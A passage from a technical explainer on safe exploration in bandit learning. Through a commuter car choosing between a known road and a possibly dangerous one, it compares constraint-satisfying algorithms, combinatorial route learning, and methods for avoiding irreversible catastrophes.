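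They reply that a small excess does little damage. Their measure penalizes an unsafe arm only for the amount by which it exceeds the limit, and they argue that slightly more nausea in a few patients can be worth it to find a good drug. This reasoning doesn't carry over well to crashes, because the excess is a difference between two small probabilities even though a crash is terrible. On a scale where 30 minutes counts as 1, wasting ten minutes on the known road adds a penalty of 0.33, while a trip on the dangerous road adds 0.0009, so the measure counts the wasted ten minutes as 370 times worse.

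The small charge also makes another of their guarantees uninformative, the one that holds however small the differences between arms are. For two arms and 10,000 trips, it caps the total charge at about 2,300, but a car that took the dangerous road on every trip would have a total charge of only 9.

The algorithm does work as intended when harm is common. In one simulation, four arms did harm in 0%, 40%, 50% and 60% of rounds, and the limit was 50%. Over 50,000 rounds, the doubly optimistic rule took the unsafe arm about 550 times. Two methods designed for total or lottery limits took it at least 8,000 times, although the best strategy in this test was to use a single safe arm. A Bayesian variant performed better still on the drug data. It applies Thompson sampling to the rewards but keeps a cautiously chosen low estimate for the risk. Drawing the risk at random too would be a mistake, because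 if the best road's risk were exactly at the limit, the draws would keep excluding it on a fixed share of days, no matter how much data had been collected on it.

Later work has extended the method without reducing crashes. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) applies it to problems where reward and risk depend on measured features of each option, and violations grow roughly as the square of $\ln T$. Gangrade and Saligrama's 2025 methods give guarantees of the same order as earlier methods with far less computation. For two unrelated roads, the lower bound leaves little room for better algorithms.

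### Striking a road off for good

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, look only for unsafe arms to remove, not for the best arm. They argue that telling a safe arm from an unsafe one takes a finite number of trials and is easier than estimating the arm's exact value. Any other algorithm can then choose among the remaining arms. They call the number of unsafe trips the "handicap" and aim to keep it below a fixed number however long the learner runs.

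Their simplest rule removes a road from the choices after its first crash. On a road with a crash chance of $p$ per trip, the first crash comes after $1/p$ trips on average. For the dangerous short road, that is 1,000 trips, or four working years. The road stays in use until a crash happens, so the expected number of crashes is one. A road ten times as dangerous would be removed after 100 trips on average, but it would also cause one crash. A car that has to learn to avoid ten dangerous roads should therefore expect ten crashes.

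The rule suits a designer who accepts only flawless roads. No real road is flawless, so the rule would eventually eliminate even the known road, after a million trips on average. It has a 1% chance of eliminating the harmless version of the short road within 10,000 trips.

Judging roads by their worst results gives the same result. Galichet, Sebag and Teytaud (2014), in *Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety*, study a rule for energy management that picks the arm whose worst result so far is the least bad. Before any crash, the worst result is 20 minutes on the short road and 30 on the known road, so the car takes the short road. After the first crash it switches to the known road and stays there unless that road has a crash too. The rule doesn't account for crashes that haven't happened yet, so it allows the same 1,000 trips on the short road and one crash.

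To avoid losing good roads, Castellano and colleagues have a second rule that tolerates some failures. It adapts the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for deciding between two hypotheses as results come in. The test compares a crash chance right at the limit $\alpha$ with a lower one, $\alpha-s$, where $s$ is a slack that the designer chooses. After $N$ trips and $k$ crashes, the road's score is

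$$\Lambda = k\ln\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-s}\;-\;(N-k)\ln\frac{1-\alpha+s}{1-\alpha}.$$

Each crash raises the road's score, and each safe trip lowers it a little. The car stops using the road once the score reaches $\ln(1/\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the tolerated chance of removing a road whose risk is $\alpha-s$ or less. Unlike Wald's original test, this one cannot end by accepting the hypothesis that the road is safe, so the car keeps testing a safe road for as long as it uses it.

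With a slack of half the limit and a tolerance of 5%, a crash adds 0.69 to the score, a safe trip subtracts 0.00005, and the car drops the road when the score reaches 3.0. Four crashes aren't enough, so the car keeps the road until at least the fifth. On the dangerous road this takes about 5,000 trips on average, but the car would practically never drop the harmless version.

A wider slack makes the test quicker. If the test compares one in 10,000 with one in a million, a single crash adds 4.6, which is enough to remove the road at any time in the first 16,000 trips. This setting is ideal for a designer who knows that the short road is either harmless or dangerous, with nothing in between. Otherwise, the test may discard roads that are within the limit. For instance, the 5% tolerance would not protect a road with a risk of one in 20,000.

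The formula that Castellano and colleagues give for the expected number of trips before removal is

$$1+\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{d(\alpha\,\|\,\alpha-s)}.$$

With a slack of half the limit, the formula gives about 155,000 trips, because it has to allow for roads only just over the limit. As the slack approaches the whole limit, the formula's result falls to a single trip, but *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* proves that the test then becomes the first-failure rule, which needs 1,000 trips on the dangerous road. The error comes from the 2020 proof, which treats the last trip before removal as an average trip when it is always a crash. The test still removes every unsafe road in finite time, but the formula is unreliable when the slack is large.

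The next table compares the three rules on the two roads.

| Rule | Trips on the short road if it is dangerous | Expected serious crashes there | If the short road is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove at first crash | 1,000 on average | 1 | 1% chance of losing it in 10,000 trips |
| Sequential test (slack of half the limit, 5% tolerance) | About 5,000 on average | About 5 | Practically never lost |
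| Doubly optimistic | About 6,600 in 10,000 trips (leading term of an upper bound) | 6 to 7 | Practically never lost |

The two removal rules can stay below the lower bound of Chen and colleagues because they may permanently remove a safe road. The doubly optimistic rule always allows a road to be tried again, so the number of dangerous trips it allows keeps growing.

All three rules succeed by the usual standards of bandit theory, since unsafe trips become a vanishing share of the total. For the doubly optimistic rule, the leading term falls from 66% of trips over a run of 10,000 to 1% over a run of a million. But the expected number of crashes rises from under seven in the shorter run to nearly ten in the longer one. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) gives the same type of guarantee for learners whose actions also change their situation, with near-safety in all but a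 shrinking fraction of episodes.

A low share is good enough if the harm is a headache or a late arrival, but if the harm is a serious crash, even the best rule in the table is hard to accept. Half the cars that follow the first-failure rule on a dangerous road will crash within about 700 trips, which is less than three working years. A hundred cars that each learn alone would have a hundred crashes. If they shared their records and all stopped at the first crash, there would still be about one crash with someone in the car.

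### Using only roads already shown to be safe

A more cautious family of methods permits an option only if its highest plausible risk, rather than its lowest, is within the limit. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) calls its version "optimistic-pessimistic", as it still uses the highest plausible reward. On the first morning, the record doesn't show whether the short road is safe, so the pessimistic car avoids it, while the doubly optimistic car takes it.

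For the short road to qualify at 95% confidence, someone else would have to make about 30,000 trips on it without a crash, which would take one commuter 120 working years. If the road is dangerous, that many trips would produce about 30 crashes.

A pessimistic learner needs a fallback until an option qualifies. According to Gangrade and Saligrama, a learner can avoid all violations with high probability only if it starts with an action known to be safe, but it needs no such action if it only has to keep the total excess growing more slowly than the number of rounds. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) credits Bernasconi and colleagues with proving that, without extra assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee both safety in every round and low regret, even in simple bandits. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) gives conditions under which this is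 also impossible in a more general setting. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), which allows losses of unlimited size, also assumes a fallback.

A learner can easily move on from its safe fallback when its options form a continuous range. A doctor who knows one safe dose can try a slightly larger one, and the result tells her something about doses larger still. One of Gangrade and Saligrama's methods picks the action that looks best and then scales it back towards the safe one. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) permits only actions that would be safe under every plausible value of the unknown quantities. When no action qualifies, or when it has explored too little, it plays a conservative action that is safe but informative. Chen and colleagues point out that such methods depend on the continuous range. The car has no option that mixes 99% known road with 1% short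 road, although whole routes that share some segments come a little closer to a continuous range.

A car can combine separate roads only by choosing between them at random, as in the method of Pacchiano and colleagues. Their method gives the untested option the largest probability that keeps the highest plausible overall risk within the limit. On the first morning, the highest plausible crash chance on the short road is 100%, so the car can take that road with a probability of only about one in 10,000, or roughly once in forty working years.

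The size of that share depends on how much of the limit the fallback leaves unused and on how dangerous the unknown short road could be. The known road already leaves 99% of the limit unused, so a safer fallback would hardly help, but better information about the short road would. If outside evidence showed that the short road's crash chance was at most one in a thousand, the same lottery could send the car there one morning in ten. On those mornings, the passenger might still face the full one-in-a-thousand risk.

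## Routes made of many road segments

The two roads in the example share no stretch of road, so the car learns nothing about one by driving on the other. Real routes overlap. Two routes to work may use the same bridge, and a car that crosses it on one route learns something about every other route that uses it. A learner that treats each route as a separate arm does not use this information.

It would also have far too many arms. A square grid of streets, ten blocks on a side, has 220 street segments and 184,756 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one. A commuter who tried a new route every working day would need 739 years to try them all. A grid twenty blocks on a side has 840 segments and about 138 billion such routes.

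Researchers model route choice as a combinatorial bandit, in which the learner picks a whole set of items at once and only certain sets are permitted. The items are road segments, and the permitted sets are the connected routes from home to work. A route's reward is the sum of its segments' rewards.

How fast the car learns depends on what it observes. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) distinguishes bandit feedback, where the learner observes only the total for the route, from segment feedback (which it calls semi-bandit feedback), where the learner observes a result for each segment it used. A car needs only a clock and a satellite receiver to get segment feedback on travel time.

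### Two trips, eight routes

Suppose the drive to work passes two junctions, and each stretch offers a choice of two streets. The travel times are fixed to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Stretch | One street | The other street |
|---|---|---|
| Home to first junction | A, 10 minutes | B, 12 minutes |
| First to second junction | C, 8 minutes | D, 5 minutes |
| Second junction to work | E, 6 minutes | F, 9 minutes |

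On Monday the car drives A-C-E in 24 minutes, and on Tuesday it drives B-D-F in 26 minutes. With segment feedback, it has now timed all six streets and can work out the time for each of the eight routes. The fastest is A-D-E, at 21 minutes, which it has never driven.

If the car recorded only the total for each trip, it would need four well-chosen trips to work out one total and the difference between the two streets on each stretch. It would have to try all eight routes if it treated them as unrelated arms. Twenty such stretches make over a million routes, but two trips still cover all forty streets.

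When travel times vary, the car has to repeat its measurements, but segment feedback still helps. *Stochastic Online Shortest Path Routing* (2013) studies data networks with random delays and finds that segment feedback significantly lowers the minimum regret that any method can achieve. It finds no such improvement from letting the learner choose its next link at every junction instead of fixing the route at the start.

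A single link can affect many routes. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) simulates a network of 74 junctions and 258 one-way links, in which several routes share one link where incidents can occur. An incident multiplies the normal travel time on that link by 3.5 but injures no one. Anyone who knows the traffic volumes can tell from the travel time on that link alone whether there has been an incident.

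Crash records can also be kept by segment. For small risks, a route's crash chance is close to the sum of its segments' crash chances. A crash-free trip over the bridge is some evidence that every route using the bridge is safe, but the streets that only the untried route uses remain untested.

Adding up segment records can overstate the uncertainty about a route's crash risk. After $N$ crash-free trips, the highest plausible crash chance at 95% confidence is about $3/N$. If a route consists of three segments that cars always drive together, adding the segments' separate bounds gives $9/N$, whereas the record of the whole route gives $3/N$. Showing that the route is within a limit of one crash in 10,000 trips therefore takes about 90,000 crash-free trips with the first method and 30,000 with the second. A careful designer would keep records of whole routes as well as segments.

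### Learning how much energy each street takes

*An Online Learning Framework for Energy-Efficient Navigation of Electric Vehicles* (Åkerblom, Chen and Haghir Chehreghani, 2020) applies segment feedback to a real city map. Its learner uses Thompson sampling to try to find the route that needs the least battery power.

Before each trip, the algorithm draws an energy figure for every segment on the map from its current probability distribution for that segment. It then runs Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard pathfinding method, on these figures to find the route with the lowest total energy use. The vehicle drives that route and measures the energy used on each segment, and the algorithm updates the distributions for those segments only. The algorithm never has to list the possible routes, because Dijkstra's algorithm returns only connected ones.

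The vehicle explores because its draws are random. A segment it has rarely used has a wide range of plausible figures, so the vehicle sometimes draws a low one for it, and the segment ends up on the route with the lowest total. The vehicle would choose an absurd detour only if it drew low figures for hundreds of segments at once, which practically never happens.

The initial beliefs come from physics. A formula estimates each segment's energy use from the vehicle's weight, the slope, rolling resistance, air drag and speed, with the speed limit standing in for the unknown real speed. If the current estimate is $m$ with standard deviation $\varsigma$, and measurements vary from trip to trip with standard deviation $\sigma$, then a measurement $y$ changes the belief to

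$$\varsigma_{\text{new}}^2=\left(\frac{1}{\varsigma^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1},\qquad m_{\text{new}}=\varsigma_{\text{new}}^2\left(\frac{m}{\varsigma^2}+\frac{y}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Suppose the formula predicts 100 watt-hours for a segment, give or take 25, and measurements vary by about 10. One trip that uses 120 watt-hours moves the estimate to 117, give or take 9. A single trip thus removes most of the uncertainty about the segment's energy use, while a year of crash-free trips on the short road barely changed the belief that it was dangerous.

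The longer journal version, *Online Learning of Energy Consumption for Navigation of Electric Vehicles*, simulates an electric truck of nearly 15 tonnes in Luxembourg, Monaco and Turin. The Luxembourg network has 2,247 junctions and 5,651 segments, with traffic speeds taken from a simulated morning rush hour. The table gives results for the better of the paper's two statistical models. It shows the extra energy used over 2,000 trips compared with always taking the best route, averaged over ten runs.

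| Trip | Greedy | Optimistic (a Bayesian form of UCB) | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg, first pair of endpoints | 364.8 kWh | 21.5 kWh | 7.2 kWh |
| Luxembourg, second pair | 220.1 kWh | 43.9 kWh | 5.0 kWh |
| Monaco | 76.9 kWh | 295.1 kWh | 56.1 kWh |
| Turin | 26.2 kWh | 59.5 kWh | 4.1 kWh |

In Luxembourg the greedy truck wasted exactly the same amount of energy in all ten runs, which suggests that it settled on the same inferior route every time. Thompson sampling did best everywhere. In Monaco and Turin the optimistic rule wasted more energy than not exploring at all, although the paper reports good results for it too. Random exploration was worse still. In a separate test on the first Luxembourg trip, a truck that explored at random 10% of the time wasted 621 kWh, compared with 165 for the greedy truck and 15 for Thompson sampling.

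Most of the energy wasted during learning seems to be wasted early. In the 2020 version, Thompson sampling had wasted 5.7 kWh after 400 trips in Luxembourg, compared with 7.2 kWh after 2,000 trips in the journal version. The comparison is rough because the two versions differ in some details.

Trucks that pool their measurements learn faster. Over 100 trips, two trucks that shared data each wasted almost a third less than a truck on its own, and the benefit of adding trucks shrank after about five. The simulation leaves out any congestion the trucks might cause each other.

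These experiments assume that knowing one segment's average energy use does not help predict another's. Nilsson and Johansson (2024), in *Learning to Navigate Over Stochastic Transport Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits*, do not make the equivalent assumption about travel time on the Luxembourg network. Their best learners use large collections of decision trees to predict a segment's travel time from its features and from results on similar segments. They did not try this on crash risk, where it might be more useful because a vehicle could learn about a street without driving on it.

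### Getting to the airport on time

Passengers care about punctuality as well as speed. In *Multi-armed bandit on-time arrival algorithms for sequential reliable route selection under uncertainty*, Zhou, Lai and Chow study a shuttle that runs repeatedly from midtown Manhattan to John F. Kennedy airport and collects traffic data while carrying passengers. One of the main intended uses is fleets of shared self-driving vehicles. For each trip, the algorithm chooses one of three routes and one of three departure times five minutes apart, which makes nine arms.

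The method is a variant of UCB. It gives each arm the score

$$Q\,G+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{N}},$$

where $Q$ is the share of trips on that arm that arrived on time, $G$ is its average reward, $N$ is the number of times the shuttle has used it and $n$ is the number of rounds. The reward is meant to fall with travel time and with arriving early or late. Zhou and colleagues tested the rule on Google travel times for one weekday in September 2017, with 169 rounds at five-minute intervals. They compared it with an algorithm from *The on-line shortest path problem under partial monitoring* (2007) that considers only travel time.

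On-time arrivals rose from 62% to 65%. The "4.8%" improvement in the abstract is this three-point difference divided by 62. In about 18% of rounds the shuttle would have been late whatever it chose, so its on-time rate could not have exceeded about 82%. The average reward rose from 0.180 to 0.299, but this is hard to interpret because the reward is one divided by a cost in minutes. A reward of 0.299 corresponds to a cost of about three minutes, which seems too low for a drive across New York. As printed, the formulas for early and late minutes both give negative numbers, so a positive penalty rate would lower the cost, which may explain the low figure.

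Zhou and colleagues note that earlier methods performed poorly when they ignored the links that routes share, but their own nine arms are separate, so a trip on one route adds nothing to the record for leaving five minutes later on the same route. One day of data, or 169 rounds, gives each arm only about 19 trials on average. At that point the square-root term is still about 0.74, more than twice the average reward, so the rule was probably still choosing largely by how rarely it had used each arm.

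### A limit on every choice

Neither application limits harm. *Probably Anytime-Safe Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, by Hou, Tan and Zhong, the paper with the self-driving car and its waypoints, does set a limit. Its main example is a social media influencer who posts a few advertisements a day. Each item (here, an advertisement) has an unknown average reward and an unknown variance, which measures how widely its results vary. The variance of a selection is the sum of its items' variances. With a set probability (95% in the experiments), the algorithm must keep this sum below a fixed budget in every round of the run.

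The learner can start safely because a result between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. With a variance budget of 0.6, for instance, any two items are certain to be safe together, even before the learner has seen any results. The algorithm uses such small selections until it has tried every item twice.

From then on, the algorithm keeps one list of selections shown to be safe, whose highest plausible variance is within the budget, and another of possibly safe selections, whose lowest plausible variance is within the budget. It picks the possibly safe selection with the highest plausible reward. If that selection has not yet been shown to be safe, the algorithm splits it into smaller selections that have, and uses these in successive rounds. To do this, it adds items to a group in order, starting a new group whenever the next item would push the current group's highest plausible variance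 over the budget.

In one simulation, the learner can take up to three of ten items each round, with a budget of 0.4 for their total variance. The best three items within the budget earn 1.25 a round and have a total variance of 0.29. At first, each item might have a variance of 0.25, so two together could exceed the budget. The learner therefore has to use them one at a time, and takes three rounds to earn what it could have earned in one. As the results narrow the range of possible variances for the steadier items, it can combine them and eventually use all three at once.

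This takes so long that the reward began to rise only after about 1.5 million rounds, or 6,000 years of commuting. An algorithm without the limit earned more from the start but exceeded the budget in almost every round. Halving a selection's distance from the budget makes it take about four times as long to show that the selection is safe. Hou and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the reward any algorithm must lose, which leaves room for improvement mainly in how that loss depends on the number of items per selection.

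### Half a route does not reach work

Splitting works for advertisements because any part of a permitted selection is also permitted, so the influencer can post one advertisement today and two tomorrow. A route cannot be split this way, because a car trying route B-D-F has to drive all three segments in the same trip.

The car could test one new street at a time and drive the rest of the trip on streets it already knows. If A-C-E is the known route, it can drive B-C-E, A-D-E and A-C-F. This only works where the routes meet at junctions. The short road in the original example has no such junction, so the car must take all of it or none.

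Even where splitting is possible, it spreads the risk over more mornings without reducing the total. Suppose each new street has a crash chance of one in 20,000 and the limit is one in 10,000 per trip. Route B-D-F would be over the limit, while each of the three mixed routes would be within it. The car would still drive each new street once, so the three mixed trips together carry at least as much risk as one trip on B-D-F.

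Variance is also a poor measure of danger on a road. Suppose a trip scores one minus its length in hours, and a crash scores 0. The dangerous short road, which takes a steady 20 minutes and has a crash chance of one in 1,000, has a variance of about 0.0004. A road that never has a crash but takes 25 minutes half the time and 35 minutes otherwise has a variance of about 0.007, roughly 16 times as high. A variance budget set between the two would permit the dangerous road and forbid the harmless one.

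Hou and colleagues say that their approach extends to other measures of risk for which suitable confidence ranges exist. A designer could therefore record crashes separately from travel time and limit the sum of the segments' crash chances. But the algorithm would then lose the selections it starts from, which are certain to be safe, because an untried street has no natural ceiling on its crash chance, whereas an untried item has one on its variance. The designer would have to supply either a ceiling based on outside evidence or a whole route known to be safe. For example, if no street's crash chance could exceed one in 40,000, a limit of one in 10,000 per trip would leave room for up to three untried streets.

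*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* reviews methods in which every action must satisfy a linear constraint with unknown coefficients. This constraint becomes a limit on a route's crash chance if the coefficients are the streets' crash chances and the action is a list of the streets used. But these methods rely on a continuous range of options, like the doctor's doses, and routes do not form one. Hou and colleagues point out that replacing even one item in a safe selection can make it unsafe.

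Starting from a whole safe route avoids splitting, but the vehicle must again work out how to leave that route. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* proves that the unavoidable regret can grow with the inverse square of the gap between the known option's average harm and the limit. When the known route's harm is close to the limit, the vehicle has little room to try untested streets.

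Later work has removed one obstacle at a time. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Combinatorial Thompson Sampling in Sleeping Semi-Bandits* (2026) presents a method for planning routes through data networks in which some links are unavailable. The method could avoid streets that a designer has forbidden, but it does not learn which streets to forbid. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) describes an earlier method by Katariya and colleagues that mixes exploration into a known baseline choice and puts a limit on each action. That method requires that one item in a selection can replace another, which is possible in the three-stretch network but not on most road maps.

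*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* accepts any collection of permitted sets, including connected routes. But it limits only the expected total shortfall against the baseline, so a run of fast trips can offset a bad one. The paper states that its guarantee does not imply the variance limit of Hou and colleagues. None of these methods keeps every trip on a connected route within a crash limit while the car is learning which streets are dangerous.

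## When a single trip can do irreparable harm

In every model so far, a car that crashes one day sets out again the next with one more crash on its record. This is reasonable for minor damage such as a dented bumper, but it models a death poorly. A death is an irreparable harm, meaning a loss that no later good performance can make up for. Much of the research on this problem calls such a loss a catastrophe.

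### Why standard guarantees need recoverable mistakes

Under a typical regret guarantee, the average regret per trip shrinks to zero as the number of trips grows. Over a long enough run, any single loss, however large, has almost no effect on that average.

Giving crashes an enormous penalty does not solve this. Suppose a designer counts a serious crash as a million lost minutes. The regret of UCB grows roughly as $\sqrt{AT}$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in proportion to the range when they vary more widely. For two roads and 10,000 trips, the square root is about 141, so, ignoring constants, the guarantee allows a loss of 141 million minutes, or 141 crashes. A car that took the dangerous short road on every trip would have about ten. Doubling the penalty also doubles the allowed loss, so the guarantee would still allow 141 crashes.

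*Learning When Not to Learn* points out that nearly all theory of repeated decisions limits the size of losses in this way, because a learner can then try everything and make up for its mistakes later. Where one action affects what the learner can do next, theorists usually also assume that the learner either restarts at intervals or can always get back from wherever its actions have taken it. A car that leaves from the same driveway every morning meets this condition only if it returns from each trip.

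Other guarantees compare the learner only with the best it could do from its present position. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that this standard ignores the harm from a disaster once it has happened. A wrecked car would meet it, because no action still available to the car would lead to a better result.

The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why some assumption is unavoidable. A learner faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no information about which is which. It can only guess, and trial and error can't help because the first choice is permanent.

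The short road is a mild version of this problem, since the example caps the chance of a crash at one in a thousand. Without the cap, the road might end at a collapsed bridge, and the car could find that out only by driving onto it. The car can avoid that risk by keeping to the known road, but then it misses out if the short road is excellent.

### An agent that never stops trying

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that never permanently rule out an option. In every environment that a computer could simulate, such an agent's expected future reward must approach the best achievable from its current position. The paper proves that in a dangerous environment the agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to reach destruction, which the paper calls incapacitation. For a car,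 incapacitation might mean sitting in a locked garage for good.

In the proof, the agent drives the short road a thousand times and then stops for good. It cannot rule out an environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the 1,001st attempt and gives the maximum reward from then on. An agent that stops would fall short in that environment and so fail the standard. The same argument works after any number of attempts, so the agent must keep repeating every behaviour forever. If each attempt has at least a fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which falls to zero. On the dangerous short road, a car's chance of avoiding a serious crash drops below 1% after about 4,600 trips.

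The theorem's one condition is that the real environment must not offer nearly maximal rewards forever, because an agent that had found such rewards could stop exploring. A weaker standard, which requires the agent to be optimal only on average over time, leads to almost the same result.

The theorem doesn't establish when the destruction will happen, and it applies only to agents that must be prepared for every computable world. A car designer can drop that requirement. One author did so as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough but never tested it.

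An agent that maximizes expected reward over its prior may also drop the requirement. In one of the paper's examples, an untried option has an even chance of never giving any reward. Otherwise, it starts giving the full reward at a time unknown to the agent and continues from then on. Trying the option at the beginning raises the agent's expected score from 0.50 to 0.59. After a failed trial at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the option will never give a reward, and it expects further trials to lose more reward than they gain. The commuter who gave up the random road lost time through the same kind of reasoning, but in a dangerous environment, stopping may keep the agent alive.

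### Drive or stay at home

*Learning When Not to Learn* lets the learner explore or decline to. Before each round, the learner sees a description $x$ of the situation, made up of $n$ numbers. It then either commits, by following a policy it already has, or abstains. Abstaining always scores 0, while committing scores at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner sees the result only if it commits.

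The average score for committing, $r(x)$, has to be positive at the origin, the point that stands for completely familiar conditions. Similar situations must also give similar results. For some constant $L$ and any two situations,

$$|r(x)-r(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

For the commuting car, $x$ could measure how much the day's road and weather differ from conditions the car already handles well. The car commits by driving and abstains by staying at home.

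| Assumption in the model | Meaning for the car | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining always scores 0 | Staying at home harms nobody and costs nothing | A passenger urgently needs a hospital |
| Committing pays at the origin | The car drives well in ordinary conditions | A fault affects every trip |
| Similar situations give similar results | Roads that look alike are about equally dangerous | One of two similar roads has a washed-out bridge |
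| Situations arrive independently from one fixed distribution | Yesterday's road and weather say nothing about today's | Snow lies for a week |
| The learner knows $L$ and how much results vary | The designer knows how fast danger can rise as conditions become stranger | The car meets a new kind of hazard |

Together, the first three assumptions limit the average loss from committing to at most $Ld$ at distance $d$ from familiar conditions. Losses are unlimited only because there is no limit to how unfamiliar conditions can be, so a car given $L$ can calculate the worst average result of today's trip before it leaves. In the two-road example, the car has no such information about the short road beyond the crash rates specified in the example.

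### Why caution is necessary and why it is not enough

The paper proves two impossibility results, and both proofs are short. One is about learners that commit on the first round whatever the situation, as standard bandit algorithms do when they begin by trying every arm. Suppose that $r(x)=1-L\|x\|$ and that extreme situations are common enough for the average distance from the origin to be infinite. Regret can't be negative in any round, so the total is at least that of the first round:

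$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[0-(1-L\|x_1\|)\bigr]\;=\;L\,\mathbb{E}\|x_1\|-1\;=\;\infty.$$

The average distance can be infinite even though every distance is finite. In the Cauchy distribution, for example, a situation ten times as strange is about a tenth as likely but causes ten times the loss. Each tenfold range of strangeness therefore adds about the same amount to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. The result still holds if the learner waits a fixed number of rounds before committing, or commits only with some fixed probability.

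Damage on a real road is always finite, but the expected damage from a careless first trip may depend mostly on rare, extreme conditions that the car has never encountered.

The other result shows that caution can fail too. Let every situation lie at distance $T$ from the origin, where $T$ is also the number of rounds. A coin toss decides whether committing always scores 1 or always scores $1-LT$. Until the learner commits, it sees nothing but zeros, so its decision to commit can't depend on how the coin fell. If it ever commits, it has an even chance of losing at least $LT-1$. If it never commits, it has an even chance of missing 1 in every round. Its expected regret is therefore at least

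$$\min\left(\frac{LT-1}{2},\;\frac{T}{2}\right),$$

which grows in proportion to $T$. With $L=1$ and 1,000 trips, driving even once costs at least 499.5 on average, and never driving costs 500. This is the Heaven or Hell problem with the option of staying at home, and the option doesn't rescue the learner.

### Exploring inside a trusted region

The paper's algorithm explores only where a mistake can do limited harm. It draws a trusted region of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and divides it into small boxes of side length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$. The learner always abstains outside the region. Inside, it tracks the average result for each box and commits unless even the highest plausible average is negative. Once a box fails this test, the learner abstains there for good.

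If a single number describes each situation and the car will make 10,000 trips, the region reaches out to a distance of 9.2 and contains about 400 boxes. The expected regret grows no faster than

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\,\Pr\bigl(\|x\|\ge \ln T\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much results vary from trip to trip. The first term covers the losses from learning inside the region, and the second counts the trips that the car refuses because conditions are too strange. For any fixed distribution of situations, both terms become a vanishing share of $T$.

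That can take a long time. With one number per situation and the constants set to 1, the first term alone is about 39,000 after 10,000 trips, while a car that never drove would lose at most 10,000. The first term drops below the most that car could lose only after about 25 million trips, and it takes even longer with more numbers per situation.

The cautious algorithm did better in simulations than its guarantee implies. Each situation was a single number $x$, and each test was run ten times for up to 500,000 rounds. In half the tests committing always scored 1, and in the other half it scored $1-|x|$, which is positive only when $|x|<1$. The situations came either from a bell curve, which produces hardly any extremes, or from a Cauchy distribution, which produces many. The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations. A form of UCB did well in three, but it failed badly when extremes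 were common and committing in them scored poorly. The paper includes no other risk-sensitive method, because its authors found none that would allow a fair comparison.

The algorithm is a doubtful guide for crashes for two reasons. First, its trusted region grows with the planned number of trips, $T$, from a radius of 9.2 for 10,000 trips to 13.8 for a million. A car with a longer working life may therefore experiment in less familiar conditions, since each loss is a smaller share of the total. That gives its passengers no reason to accept more danger. Second, the paper acknowledges that no error in its model is irreparable for every $T$, because a long enough run makes up for any loss.

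The other difficulty is that crashes are rare. Suppose that a crash counts as 100,000 lost minutes and that the short road lies inside the trusted region. If the road is the dangerous kind, using it loses 90 minutes a trip on average, but nearly every trip gains ten. With results this uneven, the algorithm needs a lot of evidence before it abandons a box. In a run of 10,000 trips, it would keep using the road until at least the sixth crash, even if the car crashed on every trip. If crashes came at their average rate, it would need millions of trips to abandon the road. The protection against rare crashes therefore comes almost entirely from the edge of the trusted region, which the designer has to put in the right place beforehand.

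### Asking someone who knows

A learner can also escape the Heaven or Hell problem by asking for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give their agent a mentor, who shows on request what he would do in the present situation. The agent tries to maximize

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance that action $y_t$ avoids a catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened yet. The product is the chance of getting through the whole run unharmed. For a year on the dangerous short road, it is the 78% worked out in the first section.

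This objective doesn't include travel time, so nobody has to decide how many minutes a death is worth. Good trips can't make up for bad ones, because every factor is at most 1. The agent never observes these chances, just as a driver sees whether he crashed but not how likely a crash was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both this total gap and the share of trips on which the agent asks for help to shrink to zero as the run gets longer. They assume local generalization, which means that an action the mentor chose in a similar situation is nearly as safe as the one he would choose now.

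Even so, they prove that the goal is unreachable in general. Suppose all possible situations are divided into many small sections, and the safe action in each section is independent of the others, so an answer about one section gives no information about the rest. Each wrong choice carries only a small risk. With a million trips, 10,000 sections and an agent that asks 1,000 times, at least nine tenths of the sections never get a question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of those. If $L=1$, a wrong choice has an average risk of one in 40,000. Over about 450,000 wrong choices, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to roughly one in 77,000, although asking the mentor every time would have kept it perfectly safe.

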